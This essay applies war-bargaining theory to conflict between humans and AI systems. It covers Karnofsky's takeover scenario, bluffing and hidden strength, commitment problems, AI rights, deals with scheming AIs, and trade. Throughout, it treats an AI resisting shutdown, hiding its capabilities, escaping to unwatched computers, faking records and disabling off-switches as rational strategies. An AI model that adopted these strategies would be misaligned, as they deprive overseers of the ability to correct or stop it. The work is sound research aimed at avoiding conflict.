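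For a networked AI, avoidance would probably mean moving copies to computers that people do not watch. This is still a confrontation if the AI does it against its operators' will. But an AI that has hidden well enough is unlikely to be shut down, so it has less reason to use violence than it had before it escaped, unless people go looking for it.

### Strength in numbers

Whether an AI would choose force over these alternatives depends largely on its chance of winning. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that this chance could be very good, even if each AI were no more capable than a skilled human. He sets aside whether AIs would want to fight and asks what would happen if they did and worked together.

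Karnofsky's main argument is that whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computers to run a huge number of copies, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one, which might take their number into the billions.

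If each copy needed ten times as much computing and training took the same amount, the estimate would fall to about 30 million copies, still far more than the number of soldiers in any army. A greater difficulty is that the copies could not yet fight as soldiers. They would run on servers in a few known places, and Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down those places if the copies' hostility became obvious.

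He therefore expects the AIs to look for a "headquarters," meaning property where they could run servers and factories in safety. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment. The allies could rent the buildings, so that everything officially belonged to people. Or the AIs might find security holes in a company's servers and fake the records to make it look as if the AIs were hard at work for the company. Even restricting AI to a few computers might not prevent this. If only a handful of copies existed, one that escaped would face little competition for the world's remaining computers and could multiply quickly.

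Karnofsky answers two common objections. The first is that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He replies that a balance of power does not help if the AIs on every side have more in common with one another than with their owners. This is true if the AIs would cooperate, but he assumes they would, and AIs with different goals might have as much trouble trusting each other as people do.

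The second objection is that people would see warning signs and act on them. Karnofsky expects some signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. He compares this to a revolution, where people who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then move quickly when they see a chance to win together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree on whether we would detect misaligned AI before it was in control.

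This part of Karnofsky's argument closely fits the calculation about waiting. In his scenario the AIs mostly behave well, which leads people to build more of them and give them more to do. Holding off on an attack therefore raises their chance of success. But the same pattern would let them prosper without a fight. Karnofsky expects that an AI headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AIs that had reached this point would be fairly safe from shutdown, so their reason for going on to attack everyone else would have to be the resource motive or a fear that people would eventually build something able to defeat them.

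The attack might then involve combat or not, depending on the method. Karnofsky mentions building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, breaking into computer systems until the AIs could disable or control most other equipment, and developing extremely powerful weapons such as engineered diseases. Robot armies could fight human armies in something like an ordinary war, but AIs that had already disabled the other side's equipment or released a disease might never have to.

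## Why rational opponents usually bargain, and how bargaining fails

An AI and its operators could make a deal instead of fighting. The theorem-proving AI, for example, would have made a deal for computer time at night if its odds of escaping had been poor enough. Political scientists who study wars between states have a general argument that a deal acceptable to both sides nearly always exists. They have also studied at length why states fight anyway.

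Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both sides know this beforehand, so both would do better to agree on the likely result and keep what the war would have destroyed. Many explanations of war show only that a country expected to gain more by fighting than by doing nothing. That country may still have been able to get more from a settlement, so Fearon asks what prevented one. The same question applies to AI, because an AI that wants what people have could bargain for it.

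Goldstein applied this approach to AI in a 2025 *AI & Society* paper. He argues that the two sides might disagree about who would win, that their relative strength might change too fast for any deal to last, and that they might be unable to agree on limits once fighting began.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that two sides, A and B, want to divide a resource worth 1. If they go to war, A wins with probability P and takes everything, but the war destroys a share d of it. War is then worth P(1 − d) to A and (1 − P)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any peaceful share of at least P(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − P)(1 − d), so A's share can be at most 1 − (1 − P)(1 − d). The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range. (Goldstein's draft misprints the upper limit as (1 − P)(1 − d), which is what war is worth to B.)

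Suppose an AI (A) and humanity (B) are in dispute over the world's computers. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war (P = 0.5), and the war would destroy 20% of the computers (d = 0.2). Each side can then expect to get 40% of the computers, on average, by fighting, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, the range would run from 72% to 92%. The range moves as the balance of power changes, but its width always equals d.

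So the side with more to lose should be willing to make large concessions. Suppose the AI holds only 10% of the computers and has an even chance of winning a war. It would rather fight than stay at 10%. People could prevent the war by giving it another 30%, which would leave them with 60% instead of the 40% they would expect from fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that this holds however large the concession has to be, as long as war is costly and both sides know all the relevant facts.

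Fearon's version of the argument also assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to getting its average result for certain. An AI that counts theorems fits this assumption if twice as many computers prove twice as many theorems. An AI that cared only about controlling every computer would not, because a 60% share would be worth nothing to it. Even then, Powell argues, both sides would prefer a lottery for all the computers to a war, because the lottery could give them the same odds without destroying anything. But the loser might fight rather than hand everything over.

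The same solution, with the same problem, applies to disputes over something indivisible. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne, which helped start the Franco-Prussian War. Probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns. Fearon thinks countries can nearly always make such a dispute divisible by adding money or other issues to it. An AI and its operators could bargain over how many copies run, on which machines and for how many hours, even though shutdown looks like an all-or-nothing question because a program either runs or does not.

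The assumption that each side can act as one is harder to satisfy. People have no government that could make an offer on everyone's behalf, and AIs might not have one either. Goldstein argues that AIs could fight without a government. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money, vote online and set up forces to protect one another. Most wars today are civil wars, and he thinks an AI rebellion inside a weak state could resemble one. But a group that can fight without a government may still need one to stop its members from breaking a peace deal. A networked AI whose copies shared a single goal might find it easier than people would to keep such a deal.

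### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range depends on both sides roughly agreeing on how a war would turn out. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while people think it has a 50% chance. With d at 0.2, the AI expects 0.64 from a war and people expect 0.4. These add up to 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides must disagree about their chances of winning before bargaining fails. If each side rates its own chances higher than its opponent does, and their estimates differ by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy, then no deal is better for both sides than what they expect from fighting.

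| Share of the resource that war destroys | Gap between the estimates that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No gap is large enough |

In the last row, both sides could be certain of winning and still be willing to split the resource equally. Whether such disagreement could cause a war between AI and humans therefore depends heavily on how much damage both expect. Their shared dependence on power stations and chip plants suggests that the damage could be high.

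Goldstein gives several reasons why a war between humans and AIs would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, where armies have little experience, and a weapon that kills people, such as a disease, may not affect software. Unlike many states that go to war, humans and AIs have not fought each other before. Developers do not write an AI's strategies by hand, so they have little insight into what it would do, and it may behave differently in a new setting than it did in tests. It would also make decisions much faster than people can.

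He recognizes that an unpredictable war need not lead to disagreement, since two equally ignorant sides might both guess 50%. So he gives further reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than a docile tool and so would, in effect, put their own chance of victory at 100%. If the AI then gave itself only a 30% chance, war would be worth 0.8 to the humans and 0.24 to the AI, which again adds up to 1.04.

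Fearon borrows a principle from the economist John Harsanyi that fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. On this view, a disagreement that comes only from different ways of reasoning shows that at least one side is reasoning imperfectly. A superintelligence should be better than people at forecasting wars, but this would correct only its own mistakes. If the AI correctly put its chance of winning at 50% and people put the AI's chance at 20%, they would expect 0.64 from a war and it would expect 0.4. These add up to more than 1, so there would still be no deal. The AI could show people its forecast, but even if they accepted that it was the better forecaster, they would know that it had a reason to exaggerate.

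This incentive to bluff is central to Fearon's explanation. Two sides with different secrets could usually find a deal by sharing them, so to explain a war we also need to know why they keep them. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders already expected some "blustering" from St. Petersburg. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese diplomats who said so, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

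An AI whose strength lay in security holes that nobody else had found would be in much the same position as Japan. If it revealed the holes to prove its strength, people would close them. It could instead give a demonstration, perhaps by shutting down a port for an hour. This would be convincing because a weaker AI could not do it, but it might also start a war. Fearon argues that convincing signals often carry this risk, because a weak side could also make a threat that carried none.

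The AI might also want to look weak, because its operators would be more likely to shut it down if it seemed dangerous, as in Saklakov's model. But people who underestimate an AI will see no reason to offer it anything, so hiding its strength could prevent a deal as effectively as exaggerating it.

Better negotiators may not be able to prevent a war. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) survey the mathematical work on the subject and prove that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when one side's strength is secret and the losses from war are small enough. This holds even if both sides are rational and an outside power would enforce any treaty they signed.

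For example, suppose a strong AI would win a war 60% of the time and a weak one 20%. People think there is a one-in-four chance that the AI they face is strong, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resource by fighting.

1. A strong AI expects 50% from a war, so it will not accept less than 50% in peace.
2. If an AI could get 50% just by claiming to be strong, a weak one would make the same claim.
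3. People would then have to give up 50% whichever AI they faced. They would rather fight, because the AI is probably weak and they expect to end up with 60%.
4. A claim to be strong must therefore carry a risk of war large enough to put off a weak AI.

Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives a chance of war of at least 10% in this case, however the two sides negotiate. If each side instead lost 15% by going to war, people could accept a deal that gave either kind of AI what the strong kind demands, and peace could be certain.

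Secret goals may be less of an obstacle to a bargain than secret strength. If people knew how strong the AI was, but not how much it valued computers or minded the losses of a war, a mediator could propose dividing the resource in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Both sides would prefer this to fighting, whatever their secret preferences, as long as they cared about shares of the resource in the ordinary way. Researchers have good reasons to worry that they cannot read an AI's goals, but for avoiding a war, measuring what the AI can do may be more useful. Goldstein's proposals include better tests of military ability, war games and research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

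Disagreement about relative strength explains why wars start better than it explains why some last so long. Powell notes that each side learns how strong the other is by fighting, so a war that began from a misjudgment should end once they have learned enough. He reports that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 went on for at least five years. It is hard to believe that the two sides were still misjudging each other after so long. A superintelligence would probably learn even faster, so a war with one that lasted for years would need another explanation.

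Learning more can also lead to war. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s did not at first know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions to find out. By August 1939, they were fairly sure that he wanted more than they would ever give. People who came to understand an AI's goals might similarly prefer fighting it to any deal it would accept.

### Deals that nobody could keep

Two sides can agree about everything and still go to war if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks AI could create a severe version of this commitment problem because its power is likely to grow.

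Suppose that people and an AI divide a resource worth 1 in each of four rounds, and that both sides value the rounds equally. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first round, but the AI then becomes much stronger, and their chance falls to 20% in each of the other three. A war in any round settles who owns the resource from then on and destroys 20% of it in that round and every later one.

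1. If people attack in the first round, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24.
2. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them in the first round is everything, which is worth 1.
3. In each later round, the AI could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting, so it will not accept less. That leaves people with at most 0.36 a round, or 1.08 in all.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.08 to them, so they do better to attack.

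The AI expects 0.96 from fighting in the first round, compared with at least 1.92 from peace. It would promise people a larger share later in return for being left alone now, but both sides know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had become stronger. Fearon points out that a declining side in this position goes to war to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

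This kind of war depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. If people's chance of winning fell from 70% to 50%, then to 35% and then to 20%, peace could be worth as much as 2.8 to them, because the AI could not demand as much in the middle rounds. They would then have no reason to attack, although they would end up just as weak. Powell gives a general condition for a single sudden shift between two very patient sides in a contest with no final round. The declining side attacks if its chance of winning drops by more than d/(1 − d), the same figure as in the table above. If war destroys 20% of the resource, a sudden drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make that side attack.

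Goldstein expects AI's power to grow for three reasons. First, language models have become predictably more accurate as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and companies have a financial incentive to continue. Second, some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. Third, AI systems may help build better ones, so each improvement speeds up the next. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, and cites historical cases in which a new railway or a large arms sale alarmed a country's rivals.

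His evidence is stronger for growth in general than for the large military shift that the argument needs. He is rightly skeptical of multiple-choice scores, but a model's accuracy at predicting text is no easier to convert into a chance of winning a war. There is also some tension between saying that nobody can predict the jump and expecting people to start a war to prevent it. In the four-round example, people attack because they know the jump is coming. If they thought the AI might not improve at all, attacking would be the better choice only if they were at least about 87% sure of the jump. At lower odds, they could keep the peace but might later find that they had waited too long.

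Even if people decided to attack an AI, they might not start a long war. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in a single preventive raid to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. A raid on a data center training a dangerous AI could be over just as quickly, particularly if the AI had no other copies.

The AI has a reason to start a fight because it expects this attack. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. This is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who mentions humans as potential threats. In the four-round example, the AI would be right to see people as a threat.

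Whether this fear would lead it to attack depends largely on how much it would gain by striking first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Suppose the AI would win 60% of the time if it struck first, because it could spread its copies before anyone reacted, but only 30% if people struck first and shut down its main sites. With d at 0.2, striking first is worth 0.48 to the AI and 0.56 to people. These add up to more than 1, so no division can give both sides that much, and either might attack even if they had been on friendly terms.

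Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it is more likely to make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. A networked AI might still be an unusually bad case, because losing every copy in the first hour would end its chances.

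Some deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch that people control. People might let an AI improve itself a little in return for something else, but the stronger AI could then demand more. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement and expects compromise on off-switches to be unusually difficult.

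This seems too pessimistic, because a small shift in power need not lead to war. According to Baliga and Sjöström, when power grows smoothly with resources and the side that receives them can at least keep short-term promises, a series of small deals may preserve the peace where one large concession would fail. Control over a networked AI's off-switch could also be conceded in small steps, because there would be many switches, one for each place where its copies run. People could give up control of a few machines, see what the AI did with them, and then decide about the next few. This would not work if a small concession could suddenly make the AI much stronger, as it might if the AI used those machines to design a better version of itself.

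Fearon also suggests that a rising power can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. An AI might therefore have its own reasons to accept a limit on its computing power, if people could check that it complied. Goldstein wants people to impose such limits, and proposes trade and property rights to make peace more valuable to both sides.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause affects how bad a war would become more than whether it would start. Enemies often hold back, for example by not using nuclear weapons or staying out of a neighboring country. He models this restraint as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

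| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0.4 for each side | 0 for the AI, 0.3 for people |
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.3 for the AI, 0 for people | 0.1 for each side |

Both sides prefer a limited war to a total one. But if the AI expects people to fight without restraint, its payoff is 0.1 if it does the same and 0 if it holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

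The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve problems like this with focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone. For example, when several people are offered a prize if they all pick the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point, because everyone can see when an army has crossed it. The difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons, or between soldiers and civilians, can also be a focal point. Schelling thought that such limits work better when they apply to both sides, so that a country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect to lose its own.

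Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing between humans and AIs. An AI might have no civilians, since any copy could join the fighting, and no cities or territory that humans could spare in exchange for ours. Its data centers might be inside human cities, so attacking them would mean killing people nearby. Distance usually weakens armies, which helps keep far-off countries at peace, but little distance would separate people from an AI that runs on computers all over the world. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons might also matter less to an AI.

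Goldstein probably overstates how little an AI would have to lose. It would need power stations, chip plants and cables, and people could offer to leave some of these alone if it spared hospitals and water supplies. He suggests something similar, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that enemies publish price lists for the damage they might do. On such a list, a human city might correspond to a particular group of computers. The harder problem would be checking compliance, because a data center could switch from proving theorems to planning attacks without looking any different from outside.

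Fearon and Powell both doubt that a stag hunt explains much about why wars start. Fearon thinks two opponents could easily solve it by talking, and an AI could talk to people throughout a war. But talking might not be enough with Goldstein's payoffs. A side that planned a total war would get 0.3 if the other side believed its promise of restraint and only 0.1 if it did not, so it would make the same promise as an honest side. The two sides might have to build trust by holding back in small ways first, which would be difficult if the AI acted much faster than people could respond.

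The lack of limits could even make war less likely. In Goldstein's table, a limited war leaves 0.8 of the resource and a total war leaves only 0.2 (d = 0.8). If both sides expected a total war, a deal would be possible however much they disagreed about who would win. With the same expectation in the four-round example, attacking would be worth only 0.56 to people, so they would accept peace even though the AI was about to overtake them. The worst case is probably one in which both sides expect a limited war but cannot keep it limited.

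### Opponents of roughly equal power

Goldstein concludes that war between humans and AIs is relatively likely, not that it is the usual result of a conflict between them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two sides can misjudge each other, or face a shift in power, and still settle. Some wars could also start for reasons outside the bargaining model. Goldstein mentions that leaders might attack AI systems to distract voters from lost jobs. Some historians think Argentina's government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 for a similar reason.

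The argument also covers only AIs of roughly human-level power, which could carry out cyber, drone or biological attacks but would face hard decisions about when to fight and when to settle. A much weaker AI would pose little threat, and a much stronger one could win while losing almost nothing.

The formulas still give an answer for an AI that strong, but it isn't very useful. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the resource, any deal in the bargaining range would leave people with between 1% and 2% of it. A disagreement of just over one percentage point about the AI's chances would be enough to rule out any deal. The AI would also have little reason to look for one, since avoiding war would save it at most 1% of the resource.

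A superintelligence might therefore face Goldstein's problems only while it was growing past human-level power. If that took years, people would have time to test the AI's strength and make a series of small deals with it. If it took weeks, the sudden shift in power would make a preventive attack more tempting, but people might not recognize the danger in time to attack.

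## Trade, legal rights and agreements between AIs

Even if people and an AI both want a deal, each side needs a reason to expect the other to keep it. Businesses that distrust each other solve this problem with contracts and courts. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs use them too. They accept that no court could enforce a promise not to go to war, because the winner could abolish the court. They hope instead that courts could enforce so many small bargains that neither side would want a war.

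### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police will take the company's side if the AI resists. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone who might help switch the AI off bears the risk of a violent reaction.

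In their model, people and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by people. Both sides aim for permanent victory, because an AI that killed only the executive who wanted to delete it would soon face many more enemies.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 for each side | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
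| **AI ignores people** | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 for each side |

Whether people attack or ignore it, the AI does better by attacking than by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and if they ignore it, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

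Only the order of these numbers matters, and it depends on assumptions that Salib and Goldstein admit others might not share. An earlier draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety* described humans and AIs as "trapped" in this dilemma by default, while the 2026 version calls this only "likely." The added caution seems right. In Saklakov's model, for instance, an AI that faces little risk of shutdown does better by complying unless it is almost sure to win.

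The dilemma could also disappear without any new law if each side depended heavily enough on the other. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed so much of what the attacker needed that its payoff was only 2,500. Each side would then prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep the peace. But the dependence has to be mutual. If a surprise attack were still worth 4,000 to the AI, it would attack whatever people did, and people who knew this would attack too, however much they relied on the AI.

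### A right not to be deleted

The simplest concession would be to forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people would still make the AI work for them nearly all the time. If the AI put up with this, its payoff would be 1,500 and people's would be 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so there would be no war.

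This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so no version of the right could satisfy both sides if exploiting an AI that did not fight back produced a total of 4,000 or less. People would also put themselves at risk if they stopped exploiting the AI, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking them. And since the right benefits the AI entirely at people's expense, the AI has good reason to doubt that people will keep respecting it.

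### Many small bargains

Trade makes both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods that are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer. If the buyer pays 3, each ends up with 3, instead of the 1 each would have had without the sale. Without a court, either could do even better by taking what the other handed over and giving nothing back, so neither would risk the deal. A court removes that temptation by making whoever cheats pay damages.

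An AI with the right to make contracts could, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need the right to own property, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, or people could force it to accept any terms by threatening to damage it. Corporations already have all three rights, although they are not human and pursue their own goals.

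Each trade is worth 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade has become the better choice.

The calculation overstates how much trade discourages an attack. In the model, an AI that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real AI would keep its earnings, so at any point it would compare the payoff from attacking with the value of future trade. If it expected another 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, it would gain more by attacking, even if it had already earned 10,000. Salib and Goldstein do say that the game must have no known end, but that condition fails for an AI with a scheduled retirement date.

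They also leave out discounting, and write in a note that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. At one trade per step, though, no number of trades would be enough for many AIs. With a discount factor of 0.99, trading at that rate forever is worth only 300, and the factor would have to be above 0.9994 for it to be worth more than 5,000. At 100 trades per step, endless trade would be worth 30,000 even with a factor of 0.99. Keeping the peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade in the near future, and a long future of modest trade may not be enough.

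Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side must trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, the AI needs to be 99.9% sure that people will keep the peace. If it is worth 6,000, the AI needs to be only 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, to AIs that are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could make such AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a believable sign of good intentions. But an AI would have to be able to look after its own interests before it got the rights. A customer talked one present-day chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Children make similar mistakes, which is why most American states let them cancel their contracts.

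There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of studies on trade and war found about twice as many linking trade with peace as the reverse. But this evidence is all about trade between humans, who have similar abilities and can't copy themselves to replace the other side's workers.

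### Could rights make a war worse?

An AI that owns property can be fined, so the law could punish small offenses without threatening deletion. But the AI could also use its property to buy weapons, political influence or the computers to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid all of these purchases and make AIs report how they used their computing power. They would also deny AIs any right to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction. Denying the right to reproduce matters most for a networked AI, which could otherwise copy itself until it far outnumbered humans.

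They argue that rights are unlikely to raise the overall risk, because in their model war is practically certain without rights, so granting them would at worst delay it. They recognize that a delay could let the AI grow strong enough to win easily, but think this would happen only under narrow conditions.

The argument is much weaker if war is not the default. Suppose there is a 20% chance of war without rights, and people would lose half the time, which gives a 10% chance of defeat. If rights cut the chance of war to 12% but gave the AI time to become unbeatable, the chance of defeat would rise to 12%. The rights would have prevented two wars in five and still left people slightly worse off. (These numbers are invented, and a larger fall in the chance of war would reverse the result.)

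A company could also offer an AI a deal without waiting for the law to change. *Making deals with early schemers*, a Redwood Research proposal, is about bargains with misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over. Suppose such an AI values control of the future at 1,000 and has a 1% chance of getting it. Trying to take over is then worth 10. If the company offers a reward worth 50, and the AI sees a 40% chance that the company will deliver it, the offer is worth 20 and the AI should accept. For a later AI with a 20% chance of taking over, trying is worth 200, so the company would have to offer more than 500 at the same 40% chance of delivery.

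Such deals therefore require the smallest reward while the AI is weak, and the reward could be smaller still if the AI trusted the company more. At present the AI has little reason to trust the company, which could take its help, keep the reward and delete it. The AI would have no right to sue. The company could not be sure of the AI either, since it might accept the reward and keep looking for a chance to take over.

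### When taking costs less than trading

Trade gives an AI a reason to spare people only while it gains more by trading with them than by taking what they have. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs can still gain from trade when they are better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them, although the accountant is slower, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

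An AI that was short of chips might hire people for a similar reason. If its only goal was to find prime numbers, any chip it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for that search. So it could pay people to maintain its servers, even if its robots would do the job better. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for its chips, however capable it became.

But this works only if the AI is short of something that people do not use. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of electricity would want the electricity that keeps people alive, and might seize it and leave them to "starve in the dark." They suggest that a powerful AI could solve this by building fusion reactors, after which chips might become the scarce resource again. However, land or cooling water might become scarce instead, and people need both.

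Because of comparative advantage, people's work could always be worth something to an AI, but it might be worth less than the land, power and materials that people use. The table gives invented values for an AI deciding what to do.

| Situation | Future trade with people | What people have | Losses from war | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do much of the work | 500 | 300 | 400 | Trade |
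| Robots do most of the work | 100 | 300 | 400 | Trade |
| Robots do most of the work, and the AI has better weapons | 100 | 300 | 150 | Take |
| People have nothing to sell but can still do a lot of damage | 0 | 300 | 400 | Leave people alone |

In the first row, trade would be enough to prevent war even if the AI lost nothing by fighting. In the second, people are no longer useful enough for trade alone to prevent war, and the losses the AI would suffer are their main protection. Better weapons reduce those losses to 150, so taking is worth 150 to the AI and trading only 100. The last row shows that people can be safe without being useful, as long as the AI would lose enough by attacking them.

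Some of Salib and Goldstein's proposals would keep the AI's losses from a conflict high. People could build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who do most of their everyday computing on other hardware. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help. If such measures raised the losses in the third row from 150 to 400, the AI would go back to trading. But the measures would have to survive the AI's first move, and a networked AI would probably plan to disable them.

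Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from people's work. They do not think every superintelligence would be in this position, since even a very capable one could have a use for people or something to fear from them.

### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. *We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes what the comparison shows, arguing that ants could do plenty of work people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks and keeping other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an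 hour.

We could not get most of the work ants could do for us by force. We don't trade with them for it either, and Grace thinks this is because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so it would not face the main obstacle to our trading with ants. It would not need to share all its ideas with us to trade. If we could just tell ants that there would be honey in the garden when they left the house, both sides would gain.

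Grace's comparison with ants is a good answer to the claim that a large enough gap in intelligence rules out trade. It is less helpful on whether trade would protect us. Grace notes that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. We could then communicate with AIs, but we would have less to offer them than ants have to offer us. One of the simplest bargains she describes is to let the ants live if they go somewhere else. An AI might offer people the same terms, and they might accept and lose their home without a fight. Salib and Goldstein would call that offer a threat, which is why they want AIs and people to be able to sue each other.

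### Could AIs trust one another?

Superintelligent AIs with different goals would have the same reasons to bargain with each other as people and an AI would, and they might be better able to make their promises believable. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when such AIs would fight wars that they would all rather avoid. Researchers and forum commenters have suggested three main ways to avoid such wars: the AIs could read each other's code, accept the result of a simulated war, or merge.

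Programs that can read each other's code can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs play the game in Salib and Goldstein's first table, and each can read the other before it moves. Both follow the same rule, which is to ignore the other program if its text is identical to their own and to attack it otherwise. The texts match, so both choose to ignore and each gets 3,000. If one side changes its program in order to attack, the texts no longer match and the other program attacks too, so the side that made the change gets 1,000 and neither side has a reason to make one.

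Anyone can write a program like this, but it is far simpler than a superintelligence. Today's advanced AI systems consist largely of billions of numbers that developers produce by training, and nobody can reliably work out from these numbers what a system will do in a war. An AI could also show its rival one program and run another. Clifton suggests that AIs could make copies of themselves for their rivals to inspect. Making copies is already easy, but a networked AI would find it much harder to prove that a copy matches the AI that controls the weapons and that there are no different versions on other computers.

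Inspection might also solve the problem of secret strength. In the earlier example of an AI that would win a war either 60% or 20% of the time, people could not safely believe the AI's claim to be strong. If a rival AI could check the claim, the two could settle whether the first AI was strong or weak. With losses of 10% for each side, both would prefer a settlement to war if it gave a strong AI between 50% and 70% of the resource, or a weak one between 10% and 30%.

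Sometimes AIs will stop hiding their strength simply because they can prove it. The strongest AI proves how strong it is, so its rivals assume that any AI that stays silent is weaker. The next strongest then has a reason to prove its strength too, and so on. This fails if the proof would reveal a weakness or a secret weapon, such as a set of security holes that no one else has found.

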